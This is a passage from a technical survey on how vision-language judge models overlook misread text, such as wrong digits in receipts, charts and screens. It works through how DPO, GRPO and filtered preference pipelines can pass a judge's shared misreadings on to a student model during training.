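| Numerical error | 86 | A billboard's goal of 25% becomes 20% |
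| Misread charts, tables or text overlays | 62 | A canceled train becomes a delayed one |
| Contradicted visible fact | 60 | A STOP sign becomes a GO sign |

In the billboard example, the question asks how many people will commute by car or public transit if the city meets its goal. The altered answer starts from 20%, and every later step is changed to match, so the result is 76,000 commuters instead of 75,000. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader can find the error only by checking the billboard. GPT-4o's answer of $43.06 for the toy guns was wrong in the same way.

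The train example tests whether a judge notices that a status is attached to the wrong train. The board lists one train as canceled and another as delayed by 45 minutes, and the altered answer swaps the two. Every word in that answer appears on the board, so a judge that only checks whether "DELAYED 45 MIN" is there will accept it, even though it sends the passenger to the wrong track.

Together, these types account for 208 of the 1,253 errors, about one in six. Some of these errors don't involve text, such as the numerical error of changing three dogs to five. Khan and colleagues report results for four broad categories, not for individual types, so the miss rates in the table above are not specific to text. All three types belong to the visual reasoning category, which also has 180 errors of other kinds, such as reversed causes. With single scores, judges had more trouble with two other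 categories, which cover visible details and the meaning of a scene. Errors in numbers and signs may therefore be somewhat easier to catch than average, but the category is too mixed to be sure.

The image-generation part of FOCUS includes a text category. In one example, the prompt specifies the word "RESERVED" painted under a wheelchair symbol, but the altered picture shows "RESERVEB". The judge has to find this error in the image itself rather than in an answer about it. Lee and colleagues found with scrambled text that a model's language prior can restore familiar words, and such a model could easily read "RESERVED" and approve the picture. Khan and colleagues report that judges had particular trouble with this category when they had a correct picture for reference. However, the category also includes missing sign boards and swapped diagram labels, so misreading letters is only one possible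 explanation.

### Errors noticed but not penalized

Each judge in FOCUS also wrote a justification. Khan and colleagues gave the Gemini judge's justifications to Gemini-2.5-Flash, a smaller model, and asked it whether they identified any mistake. Some justifications identified a mistake even though the judge had not lowered the score. This happened more often with single scores than in comparisons.

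Counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly, so the judge didn't mention most of the missed errors either. The check also accepted any mistake the judge named, even if it wasn't the planted one. A remark in the justification affects training only if the pipeline uses the justification.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. Khan and colleagues tested low, medium and high reasoning settings with their most structured prompts. On written answers, judges using more reasoning missed fewer errors when scoring a single answer but generally missed more when comparing answers. The models' reasoning was hidden, so the researchers couldn't tell why. Longer reasoning gives a judge more opportunity both to check a digit and to abandon a correct first impression.

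### Judges that see correctly and rank wrongly

Park and colleagues more directly studied the gap between what a judge perceives and how it grades, which they call perceptual judgment bias. They had judges rank a correct answer against a version with a planted visual error but otherwise intact reasoning. The table divides the wrong rankings by whether the judge correctly answered a direct question about the image.

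| Judge | Ranked wrongly, direct answer wrong | Ranked wrongly, direct answer right | All wrong rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

Flex-Judge's developers trained it to judge using only text. Perception-Judge is the version that Park and colleagues trained further. Qwen2.5-VL answered the direct question correctly in more than half of the cases it ranked wrongly. Park and colleagues conclude that following the answer's text is a bigger problem than failing to see the image. The difference is modest for Qwen2.5-VL, at 2.4 points, and larger for Flex-Judge, at 4.7.

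These percentages are shares of all comparisons, so they can't be used directly as a and b in the formula. Converting them requires knowing how often the judge answered the direct question correctly. If Qwen2.5-VL answered 75% of the questions correctly, it would have ranked 16.4/75 = 22% of those pairs wrongly, compared with 14.0/25 = 56% of the pairs where it misperceived the image. Misperception would then be far more damaging when it occurs, even though it causes fewer of the wrong rankings.

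The first column doesn't measure shared misreadings either. A judge that counts four apples when there are five has misperceived the image, but it doesn't share the error of an answer that says six. It may also still rank the answers correctly by chance. If a judge chose at random whenever it misperceived the image, half of those choices would be right, and 14.0% wrong rankings would correspond to misperceptions in 28% of the pairs.

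Park and colleagues also compared errors in perception alone with errors in both perception and reasoning. Existing judges identified the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the other answer had both problems, but their accuracy dropped by more than 10% when only the visual detail was wrong. A judge can notice bad reasoning without looking closely at the image, but it has to check the image to catch a misread price followed by correct arithmetic.

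The planted errors mostly concern color, count and position, so the rates for printed text could be quite different. Reading a digit is visually harder than recognizing a red car, so misperception would probably cause a larger share of the errors.

### Training a judge on planted errors

To build Perception-Judge, Park and colleagues started with answers from an existing preference dataset and kept only those that matched the known correct answer. A strong model listed three to six visual details that mattered to the question but didn't appear in its wording. It then wrote two wrong versions of each answer, both with a changed visual detail. One kept the structure of the reasoning, and the other added a reasoning error. The researchers discarded any version that still reached the right answer.

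The judge had to rank the correct answer first, the answer with only a visual error second, and the answer with both errors last. Its reward was 1 for the right order, 2/3 for swapping two adjacent answers, 1/3 for orders further from the right one, and 0 for the reverse order. About 3,000 examples were enough to reduce Flex-Judge's wrong rankings from 23.5% to 14.3%.

After training, wrong rankings fell by 46% where the judge's direct answer was correct and by 29% where it was wrong. The training seems to have improved the judge's use of what it read more than its reading. However, the errors in training and testing were produced by the same kind of rewriting, so the judge may also have learned to recognize features of those errors that a student's own misreading might not have.

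Scanned receipts from the SROIE collection made up 14% of the training examples, and the instructions for listing visual details include "text/numbers" as one possibility, so some of the planted errors were probably wrong numbers on receipts. Even so, the judge's agreement with human raters didn't improve consistently on images with a lot of text. The table shows the change for Flex-Judge and for a second judge, based on Qwen3-VL-4B. Score agreement is a correlation, where 1 is perfect, and comparison accuracy leaves out ties.

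| Part of the benchmark | Score agreement, Flex-Judge | Score agreement, Qwen3-VL | Comparison accuracy, Flex-Judge | Comparison accuracy, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.437 → 0.429 | 0.489 → 0.489 | 59.5% → 59.4% | 56.7% → 59.7% |
| Charts | 0.513 → 0.545 | 0.607 → 0.609 | 56.4% → 54.6% | 51.3% → 53.2% |
| Infographics | 0.301 → 0.358 | 0.405 → 0.401 | 69.3% → 71.5% | 69.6% → 74.9% |
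| Whole benchmark | 0.404 → 0.466 | 0.419 → 0.457 | 62.3% → 64.5% | 66.3% → 69.1% |

Park and colleagues cite the gains on infographics as evidence that the training helps with tasks that need precise OCR. The part labeled "Text" supports this less, since three of its four results stayed level or fell slightly. These figures measure agreement with human raters on the overall quality of answers, and a judge could get better at catching wrong digits without agreeing with the raters more often. But they do rule out a large general improvement in judging answers about text.

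The planted errors may also explain less of the improvement than they seem to. In a separate experiment with 10,000 examples per version, Flex-Judge's score agreement rose from 0.404 to 0.454 after training on ordinary preference pairs. Using pairs with planted errors instead brought it to 0.458, and rewarding the full ranking brought it to 0.476. So most of the gain in agreement came from training on preferences of any kind. Park and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for how often the judge missed a planted visual error, where training on planted errors should help most.

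### Grading handwritten mathematics

Grading handwritten schoolwork is a more direct test of judging text in images, because the judge has to read the answer it is grading. In *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?*, Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the solutions to 609 problems for grades 7 to 12. Forty-three people copied the altered solutions by hand and photographed them with their phones, producing 2,244 images with natural variation in handwriting, paper and lighting.

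Many of the errors involve only a few characters. In 156 solutions, the final number is wrong, for example because of swapped digits or a misplaced decimal point. Another 167 contain a number or expression miscopied from the question, such as 54 for 45. Others have errors in mathematical concepts, units or symbols, while 340 solutions have only superficial changes that a judge should ignore.

Nath and colleagues asked nine vision-language models to detect the errors, find the line they were in, and correct them. Detection alone is a weak test, because a judge that called every solution wrong would be right about 85% of the time. Correction is harder to get right by guessing, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, succeeded 77% of the time. That figure covers all types of error and comes from a model now several generations old, so it doesn't estimate how often current judges miss a wrong digit.

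Some models judged the solutions more accurately when Nath and colleagues replaced the handwriting with print or plain text. The mathematics and the planted errors were the same, so at least some of the earlier failures came from misreading the handwriting. This comparison separates reading from judging more cleanly than asking a second question does, because the judge performs the same task each time.

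Nath and colleagues also had models transcribe the handwriting and then grade their own transcriptions. This makes the reading step visible, but it can remove the error before grading begins. If the question has 45 and the solution miscopies it as 54, a model may transcribe the 54 as 45 because the question has 45. It would then grade the corrected version and approve a solution that is still wrong on the page.

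## Why judge and student share the same misreading

To share a student's misreading, a judge has to fail on the same text and also produce the same wrong string.

Suppose the student and the judge both misread the last digit of 28.88, independently of each other. If the student reads it as wrong digit i with probability pᵢ and the judge does so with probability qᵢ, they give the same wrong digit with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ. If each model's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, this probability is 9 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%. If both models instead read a 6 in 60% of their errors, a 3 in 30% and a 0 in 10%, it rises to 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%.

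| Student's wrong digits | Judge's wrong digits | Same wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over nine digits | Evenly over nine digits | 11% |
| 6 (60%), 3 (30%), 0 (10%) | 6 (60%), 3 (30%), 0 (10%) | 46% |
| 6 (60%), 3 (30%), 0 (10%) | 0 (60%), 3 (30%), 6 (10%) | 21% |
| 6 (60%), 3 (30%), 0 (10%) | Only other digits | 0% |

The models match often only if they tend to produce the same wrong digits. To match on a whole price, they also have to misread the digit in the same position. If each model misreads one of the four digits, and each position is equally likely, the first two rates drop to 3% and 12%.

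The share of the student's misreadings that the judge also makes, s in the earlier formula, is the probability that the judge misreads the text too, multiplied by the probability that its wrong string matches the student's. If the judge misreads the last digit in half the cases where the student does, s is 23% with the shared lookalikes and 6% with evenly spread errors.

### One model reading the same screens again

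The most direct measurements compare a model with itself. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, studied agents that operate phone apps. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, lists the text, icons and switches in each screenshot, and a language model uses that list to choose the next action. The apps run on a simulator that supplies a correct list for every screen, so the researchers could identify every error. They counted an element as misread if Qwen3-VL-4B left it out or got its text or state wrong.

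They then checked whether elements misread in one episode (one attempt at a task) were misread again in another. The table compares the results with what independent errors at the same rate would produce.

| Reader | Misread again | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, random sampling on | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.7% | 24.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.7% | 77.6% |

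InternVL3-8B missed most elements under this prompt, so even independent errors would often have recurred.

These rates mostly concern omissions. On 1,007 further screenshots, the 4B reader left out 8,514 elements and got the text of 1,297 wrong. Xu and Wang also found that when the 4B reader got the same text wrong in two episodes, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9% of the time. As a control, they generated artificial errors at the reader's measured rates, drawing new ones for each episode, and these matched 45.6% of the time. The similarity to the 46% above is a coincidence. The control rate is probably this high because many artificial errors have only one possible result, such as merging a label with its neighbor.

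The simulator makes repeated misreadings more likely than they would be on real phones, because it renders a repeated screen identically. Of the 1,007 screenshots, 64% were exact copies of earlier ones. With random sampling off, a model should give nearly the same output for the same image. With sampling on, the reader still misread 84.6% of the same elements, so the repetition doesn't depend entirely on that setting. Misreadings also recurred on screenshots from real apps.

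These results compare one model across runs, so they are direct evidence only about self-judging, where the judge is a copy of the student. Such a judge would probably read 28.86 again. The results don't measure how often InternVL3-8B would write the same wrong text as Qwen3-VL-4B.

Planted errors may not fall where real misreadings do. On one example screen, 19 of 24 artificial misreadings were on elements that the real reader had never misread. Across tasks, the agent's success with artificial errors correlated at 0.62 with its success on real screenshots, while two runs on real screenshots correlated at 0.90. A judge test that plants errors at random would similarly put most of them where models rarely fail.

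### Is the image encoder to blame?

Much of the available evidence suggests that shared misreadings come from the language model rather than the image encoder. A shared encoder is still a plausible cause, because two models that use the same one would lose the same details.

Xu and Wang fine-tuned the 4B reader on about 2,000 screenshots with correct lists, changing only the language model and keeping the image encoder frozen. The fine-tuned reader misread 225 texts on the 1,007 screenshots, down from 1,297, so the frozen encoder must have preserved enough detail to read most of the texts the original reader got wrong. The agent completed 80.9% of its tasks with the fine-tuned reader, compared with 43.0% with the original reader and 87.5% with correct lists.

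The reader may also have learned which labels are common in these apps. On screens whose lists were not in the training data, the overall error rate still fell from 27.0% to 2.9%. On apps excluded from training, it fell from 26.3% to 7.6%, and the agent's success did not measurably change.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, found a similar pattern in questions about general images. He blurred the region that a question asked about and measured how far the model's predictions for the next token moved:

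sensitivity = KL( p(token | image, question) ‖ p(token | blurred image, question) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Six models tended to be insensitive to the blur on the same samples. The rank correlation between two models' sensitivities averaged 0.51 within a family and 0.37 across families.

Zhang then took 83 samples on which blurring had barely changed Qwen3-VL's output and trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's encoder. The classifiers distinguished blurred from clean images with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' most likely token changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples. The encoders' output therefore contained information about the blur that mostly didn't affect the answers. The model families use different encoders, so models can fail to respond to blur in the same images without sharing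 an encoder.

Zhang attributes the agreement between families to similar pretraining, but some of it could come from the test itself. All six models got the same blurred images, and if the software blurred the wrong region, the blur gave none of them a reason to change its answer. Most of the questions were not about text. Most also had only two possible answers, so any two models that got the same question wrong gave the same wrong answer.

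### Lookalikes, likely words and related models

Even unrelated models would share misreadings if they favored the same lookalike digits. Individual models confuse similar shapes, but no evidence shows that different models favor the same lookalikes. The 60/30/10 split above is an illustration, and real splits could be more or less concentrated.

There is better evidence for the role of likely words, since two models that both restore a scrambled word to its original form make the same misreading. Lee and colleagues found that such restorations made up 59% of errors for olmOCR-2-7B and 31% for Qwen3-VL-4B. If the models restored words independently, both would restore the word in 18% of the cases where both misread it. The true figure may be higher, because some words, such as short ones, are easier to restore. All five vision-language models that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested also had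 trouble with altered text, but that doesn't prove they wrote the same words.

Related models may also have learned the same expectations from the same data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on multiple-choice questions. In one set, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. When both were wrong, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, a related text-only model, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Adding vision to a language model evidently left most of its errors on text questions unchanged.

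Having the same developer was associated with 2.2 points more agreement on errors in that set and 6.6 points more in a second set, where having the same architecture was associated with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. A stronger judge might therefore make fewer errors overall but share a larger part of them with a strong student. These results come from text questions with a few fixed options, so applying them to transcription, where a model can write almost any string, is an inference.

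Developers have paired related models as judge and student. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, was one of the judges in Qwen3-VL's training. A larger model from the same family may not read text much more accurately than a smaller one. In Xu and Wang's tests on the same reduced screenshots, Qwen3-VL-8B left out 4,720 elements, far fewer than the 4B version's 8,514, but it got the text wrong on 1,237, nearly as many as the 4B version's 1,297. These counts don't show whether the two models made the same errors.

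A judge with a different design may be less likely to repeat the student's misreading. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compares Qwen with TrOCR, a model built only for OCR, on historical documents. The two had similar overall accuracy. TrOCR's errors stayed closer to the visible letters, although one error could lead to others in the same line. Qwen's errors were more often plausible text, and they sometimes silently normalized the old spelling.

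### When agreement means the answer is right

Developers sometimes treat agreement as a sign that an answer is correct. Khanbayov and Kurban (*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, 2026) tested this with charts that a program drew from known data. They produced each chart in eight styles, varying features such as colors, fonts and plotting software, and asked each model the same question about every version. The correct answer was always the same, so any disagreement among a model's eight answers came from the model. They tested two Qwen2.5-VL models and one InternVL2 model, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

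To separate misread values from faulty reasoning, Khanbayov and Kurban asked the model separately for the values needed for the answer, such as the heights of two bars when the question was about their difference. The model got at least one value wrong in 80.4% of cases. It got every value right but the answer wrong in 5.6%, which they counted as reasoning failures, and got everything right in 12.8%. The published shares add up to 98.8%, although the three groups should cover all cases.

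Depending on the model, 55% to 62% of the cases with a wrong value still had a correct final answer, so the 80.4% is not the share of wrong answers. A model can misjudge the heights of two bars and still identify the taller one. Khanbayov and Kurban also did not validate the separate questions, so a model may have read a value correctly while answering the main question but misread it when asked for it directly.

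They derive a condition under which agreement guarantees a correct answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives the correct answer and β the probability of its most common wrong answer. Errors are spread out to level L if

β ≤ (1 − p)/L

Each wrong answer then has a probability of at most 1/L, so any answer with a higher probability must be correct. If a model's misreadings of a digit are spread evenly over nine wrong digits, L is 9 and the threshold is 11%. With the 60/30/10 split, L is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 and the threshold is 60%. If the model always makes the same error, L is 1, and even complete agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct.

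The model's probabilities have to be estimated from a few answers, here eight per chart. When the majority answer to a question with a fixed set of answers was wrong, the median L was 1.33 to 1.50, depending on the model, which puts the threshold at 67% to 75%. In 27% to 31% of these cases, all the wrong answers were the same. L would probably be higher for transcriptions, because some of these questions, such as whether a trend is rising or falling, have few possible wrong answers.

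Agreement still predicted accuracy. In the group with the highest agreement, the models were right 86% to 92% of the time. Agreement across redrawn charts was a better predictor than agreement across repeated answers to a single image, which fits Xu and Wang's finding that a model tends to repeat its misreadings.

### Evidence that different models make different errors

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four commercial models on eye charts. Each chart had 61 copies of the letter E, rotated to face right, left, up or down, and the models had to name each direction. The task measures whether models can perceive orientation, not whether they can read text. The table shows the results for each model's faster mode.

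| Model | Accuracy | Most common wrong direction | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | Right | 53% |
| Claude | 76.3% | Down | 80% |
| Grok | 64.1% | Right | 73% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | Right | 59% |

Wasif and colleagues emphasize that each model had a characteristic error. In the slower reasoning mode, 80% of GPT's errors were "up", while Claude's most common error was still "down" and Gemini's was still "right". But in the faster mode, the most common error for three of the four models was "right", the direction of an ordinary E. If Grok and Gemini both misread a symbol in that mode, and their errors were independent, both would answer "right" about 43% of the time.

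The researchers also took the most common answer across all models, modes and human operators as a consensus. Each model's rate of agreement with this consensus in each mode correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy (0.998). The models' own answers were part of the consensus, which raises the correlation slightly. More importantly, the consensus was usually right because most of the models were, and Wasif and colleagues warn that it would be misleading where models share a bias. That warning applies to a judge and a student that both misread a number as 28.86, because they agree on a wrong answer.

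Consistency within one model was far less useful. On charts where every E faced the same way, Gemini's faster mode gave every symbol the same label 96% of the time, though its overall accuracy was 43.0%.

The same model family can read an image differently in different settings. With a prompt that explained how to tell which way each E faced, Claude scored 98.6% through its API but 71.7% in the faster mode of the chat app. Nearly all of the gap came from the chart of upward-facing Es, where it scored 100% through the API and about 0% in the app. The two settings may have differed in image processing, hidden instructions or model version. A judge also usually gets a different prompt from the student, so even a copy of the student might not repeat every misreading.

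Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, examined 210 vision-language models on OCRBench, a benchmark of reading tasks, and report that correct outputs from different models cluster together while wrong ones diverge. In one test, they compared each model's output with that of a single reference model, either Qwen2-VL-7B or Qwen2-VL-72B. For most models, accuracy rose as the researchers required closer agreement with the reference to keep an output.

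This suggests that most misreadings are not shared, but the method measures how similar the strings are, not whether wrong strings are identical. The strings 28.86 and 28.88 share four of five characters, so they look similar even though one is wrong. If both models write 28.86, the method counts this as perfect agreement.

No published study appears to count how often different vision-language models produce the same wrong string on the same documents, so s is unknown for a judge and student from different families. It may be low for invented text, given the variety that Gardella and colleagues observed, but clearly printed digits could be different.

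### Learning misreadings from the judge

A student could also learn misreadings from its judge. If developers fine-tune the student on the judge's transcriptions, and some have 28.86 where the receipt has 28.88, the student learns to produce the judge's error. This is a conjecture, since no study seems to have measured it for text in images.

The closest evidence comes from a model trained on its own answers. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the majority answer from its eight readings of each chart, without checking whether that answer was correct. They trained it on 250 charts of five types and tested it on those types and two others. In all five runs, the model's readings of the two new types agreed more after training, but the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points.

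The experiment covers one model and one kind of synthetic chart. Kaya and colleagues had earlier reported gains on nine benchmarks from similar training with other images and models, so the result probably depends on how often the majority answer is right at the start. With a separate judge, the student would learn the judge's errors instead of reinforcing its own, and the judge would likely share each misreading the student adopted.

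## What training does with a misreading the judge accepts

Common training algorithms use the judge's ratings without checking them against the image, so a judge can pass a misreading on to a student without transcribing anything itself. If the image shows 28.88, the judge only has to rate an answer of 28.86 above the correct one.

### One wrongly labeled pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the usual way to train on preference pairs. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, give its loss for one pair, which in simplified notation is:

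loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is the probability the student gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability given by a copy of the student frozen before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds when the student moves away from the copy.

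Suppose the student initially answers 28.88 in 75% of cases and the misreading, 28.86, in the other 25%, and the judge prefers the misreading. Before the first update, the student and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training makes the two answers equally likely, the odds of the misreading triple, from 1:3 to 1:1. The number inside σ is then 0.1 × log 3 = 0.11, and the loss falls to 0.640.

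So the loss improves while the student's accuracy on this receipt drops from 75% to 50%. Training also still pushes the student toward the misreading almost as strongly as before, because the size of each update depends on how far the student is from satisfying the label, and that factor has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.47.

The loss can also fall when the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the chosen one doesn't become more likely, as *SP-DocReader* (Liao, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes for a similar loss. A wrongly labeled pair could therefore teach the student to avoid 28.88 without teaching it 28.86, and it might start to answer 28.80.

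Liao and colleagues add a second term that directly raises the probability of the correct tokens. They use no judge, because the preferred text is always the page's known transcription and the rejected text is the student's own attempt. Three rounds of this training lowered the character error rate of the student, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 2.40% to 1.11%. The extra training may explain some of the gain, but a preference loss can evidently correct small misreadings when the labels are right.

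A pair affects the digit more when little else differs between the answers. If the answers are identical up to the last digit, everything before it cancels out of the loss, and the update concentrates on that digit and whatever follows. If the wording differs too, the digit is only a small part of what the student learns from the pair.

### Eight answers in a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns the rewards for a group of answers into advantages:

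advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely. Suppose the student answers the receipt question eight times, with 28.86 six times and 28.88 twice.

| Judge | Reward for 28.86 | Reward for 28.88 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of 28.86 | Advantage of 28.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the misreading | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
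| Reads the total correctly | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Accepts both answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the formula gives 0/0, and software typically adds a small constant to the denominator so that the result is zero.

The rarer answer always gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. When the judge makes the same misreading as the student, training pushes each correct answer down three times as hard as it pushes each wrong one up. If the student had misread the total in two of eight attempts, the same judge's scores would give each of those two answers an advantage of +1.73, so an occasional misreading could become a regular one.

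The rewards are also equal if all eight answers are 28.86, whether the judge accepts or rejects them. So even with a perfect judge, this kind of reward can't correct a misreading that the student makes every time.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If the judge gives the six misreadings 0.81 and the two correct answers 0.80, the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73. So a judge that overlooks the digit and scores the wrong answers slightly higher for their wording has the same effect on this group as one that misreads the receipt.

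In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with eight answers per question and tried combining a reward model with known answers. An answer that exactly matched the known one got a reward of 1, and any other answer got the reward model's score, converted to a number between 0 and 1.

Under this rule, a misreading can't score higher than an exact match, but it can still get a positive advantage. Suppose one answer matches and scores 1, and the reward model gives one misreading 0.9 and the other six 0.2. The mean is 0.39, so the match has an advantage of +1.88 and the misreading that scored 0.9 has +1.57. If no answer matches, the reward model's scores alone determine which answers become more likely.

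### Random errors and repeated errors

A judge that makes random mistakes does much less damage. Suppose it gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, whatever the text looks like. Correct readings then get an average reward of 0.8 and misreadings 0.2. The judge will reject both correct answers in 4% of groups like the one above, but over many receipts the student still moves toward the correct reading. The average difference in reward is 1 − 2e for an error rate e, which favors the correct reading as long as the judge is right more than half the time.

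A judge that shares the student's misreadings repeatedly makes errors on the same kind of text. It could be right about 95% of receipts but wrong about nearly all of those from one printer whose 8s look like 6s. Collecting more receipts from that printer doesn't help, because training on them reinforces the student's misreading.

Asking the judge several times only helps with random errors. If it is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts is wrong 10.4% of the time. But if it misreads the text as 28.86 every time, all three verdicts are wrong. Repeated misreadings like this may be common, since Xu and Wang's screen reader nearly always wrote the same wrong text when it misread the same element twice.

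Random errors don't cancel out completely either. A rare product code may appear in only one pair, and the student may learn the wrong label if training repeats that pair several times. Real judges presumably make both kinds of error, but no study seems to have measured the proportion of each for text in images.

### A misread claim in RLAIF-V

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, developed an influential early alternative to using GPT-4V as the judge. They broke each answer into small claims that a weaker, openly available model could check:

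1. The student answers the same question several times with different random seeds, so the answers differ in content more than in style.
2. A language model splits each answer into factual claims. "The total is 28.86, and the customer paid by card" becomes two claims.
3. The language model turns each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Is the total 28.86?"
4. The judge looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and for "no".
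5. The answer loses a point for every claim where "no" is more likely. In each pair with different scores, the answer with the higher score is the preferred one.

The student then trains with DPO on a sample of these pairs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the process four times, using 4,000 instructions in each round.

The judge approves a misreading in the fourth step, since the earlier steps only copy the number. If it reads the total as 28.86, it answers "yes" to the claim that the total is 28.86 and "no" to "Is the total 28.88?" The correct answer, 28.88, loses a point, and the misread one becomes the preferred answer.

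The judge might also answer "yes" to both questions, because each supplies a plausible number to agree with. The totals then don't affect the ranking, and the correct answer can lose because the judge wrongly rejects its claim about the card. The judge's confidence doesn't matter, since a 51% "yes" counts the same as a 99% "yes".

Checking claims separately has an advantage for text because the total gets its own verdict and the question directs the judge to the relevant line. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the pairs made this way, compared with 66.7% when the judge gave each answer an overall score. But these figures also count pairs where the evaluators thought both answers were equally good, and they aren't specific to text.

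In one experiment, LLaVA-NeXT, a model with 34 billion parameters, judged the answers of the much smaller LLaVA 1.5. After training, LLaVA 1.5 described objects that weren't in the image 80.7% less often. In another, the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM judged its own answers, and its rate of such errors fell by 76.8%.

Reading improved far less, although some of the training questions came from TextVQA, a dataset about text in photos. Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared the students' answers with GPT-4V's on 28 test questions about text. LLaVA's win rate for trustworthiness rose from 33.9% to 37.5%, and OmniLMM's fell from 33.9% to 32.1%. Each question is worth 3.6 points, so neither win rate changed by more than the value of one question.

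### Which pairs survive filtering

More recent pipelines often filter pairs before training. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) had two small commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, check 8,386 existing pairs. It kept the 7,818 pairs (93%) that at least one model approved. Another model tried to repair the preferred answers in the rest.

This rule keeps a pair if one judge shares the misreading, even if the other judge reads the text correctly. Suppose each judge approves 30% of the pairs whose preferred answer contains a misreading and 90% of the correctly labeled pairs. The table shows how many pairs are kept when one approval is enough and when both are required.

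| Pairs | One approval is enough | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading preferred, judges err independently | 51% | 9% |
| Misreading preferred, judges always err together | 30% | 30% |
| Correctly labeled, judges err independently | 99% | 81% |

If the judges make different errors, requiring both to approve a pair removes most wrong pairs, along with some good ones. Alqahtani and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can keep disputed pairs, and they didn't have people audit the result. Training on their filtered data reduced invented objects slightly more than training on the unfiltered data did, but they also changed the loss, so the filter may not be the reason. They didn't test how well the model reads text in images.

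*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter rule. The method breaks the student's description of an image into objects, attributes and relationships, and labels an element as correct or invented only if two verifiers agree. The student then rewrites its description using these labels, and the revision becomes the preferred answer.

For attributes and relationships, both verifiers are Qwen3-VL models, which may well share misreadings. The method also has no separate category for text, so a misread number could remain in both the chosen and the rejected description. DPO would then do little to make the misreading more or less likely.

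Yu, Hong and colleagues first give each question to four models and keep only the questions on which the models disagree. This removes any question that all four misread in the same way, so training neither reinforces that error nor corrects it.

Each remaining question gets a checklist of criteria with reference answers, which come from human annotations where the dataset has reliable ones and otherwise from several strong models. A judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 in three separate runs, and the median is the final score. A preferred answer must get full marks on the essential criteria, except that one may get a half mark. A rejected answer must fail at least one essential criterion or get half marks on two.

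If the checklist gives 28.88 as the essential total, an answer of 28.86 should fail. But if the judge gives half credit for being two cents off, that answer can still be chosen as the preferred one. If the checklist itself contains a misread total, a judge that follows it will reject the correct one.

### Text-reading scores before and after

The table compares students before and after training with AI feedback on tests that involve reading text or figures. All scores are percentages except those for MME's OCR section, which is scored out of 200.

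| Study | Student | Feedback | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Hong and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B | Checklist filtering | ChartQA | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| Yu, Hong and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B | Outcome-based filtering | ChartQA | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Lim and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Two verifiers must agree | MME, OCR | 125.0 | 140.0 |
| Lim and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Two verifiers must agree | MME, OCR | 132.5 | 72.5 |
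| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Reward model | MathVista | 61.8 | 60.9 |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Reward model and known answers | MathVista | 61.8 | 64.3 |

Outcome-based filtering, a coarser method without the checklists, lowered the student's scores on all three benchmarks that Yu, Hong and colleagues used. The largest drop was on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. The checklists turned this loss into a small gain, but they also gave the judge reference answers, so the gain doesn't mean that the judge read the charts better by itself.

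MME's OCR section has only 20 images, each with two yes/no questions. *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025) reproduces two of the questions, one about a misspelled name in a logo and one about a wrong phone number. The score is the percentage of correct answers plus the percentage of images with both answers correct, so random guessing gives about 50 + 25 = 75.

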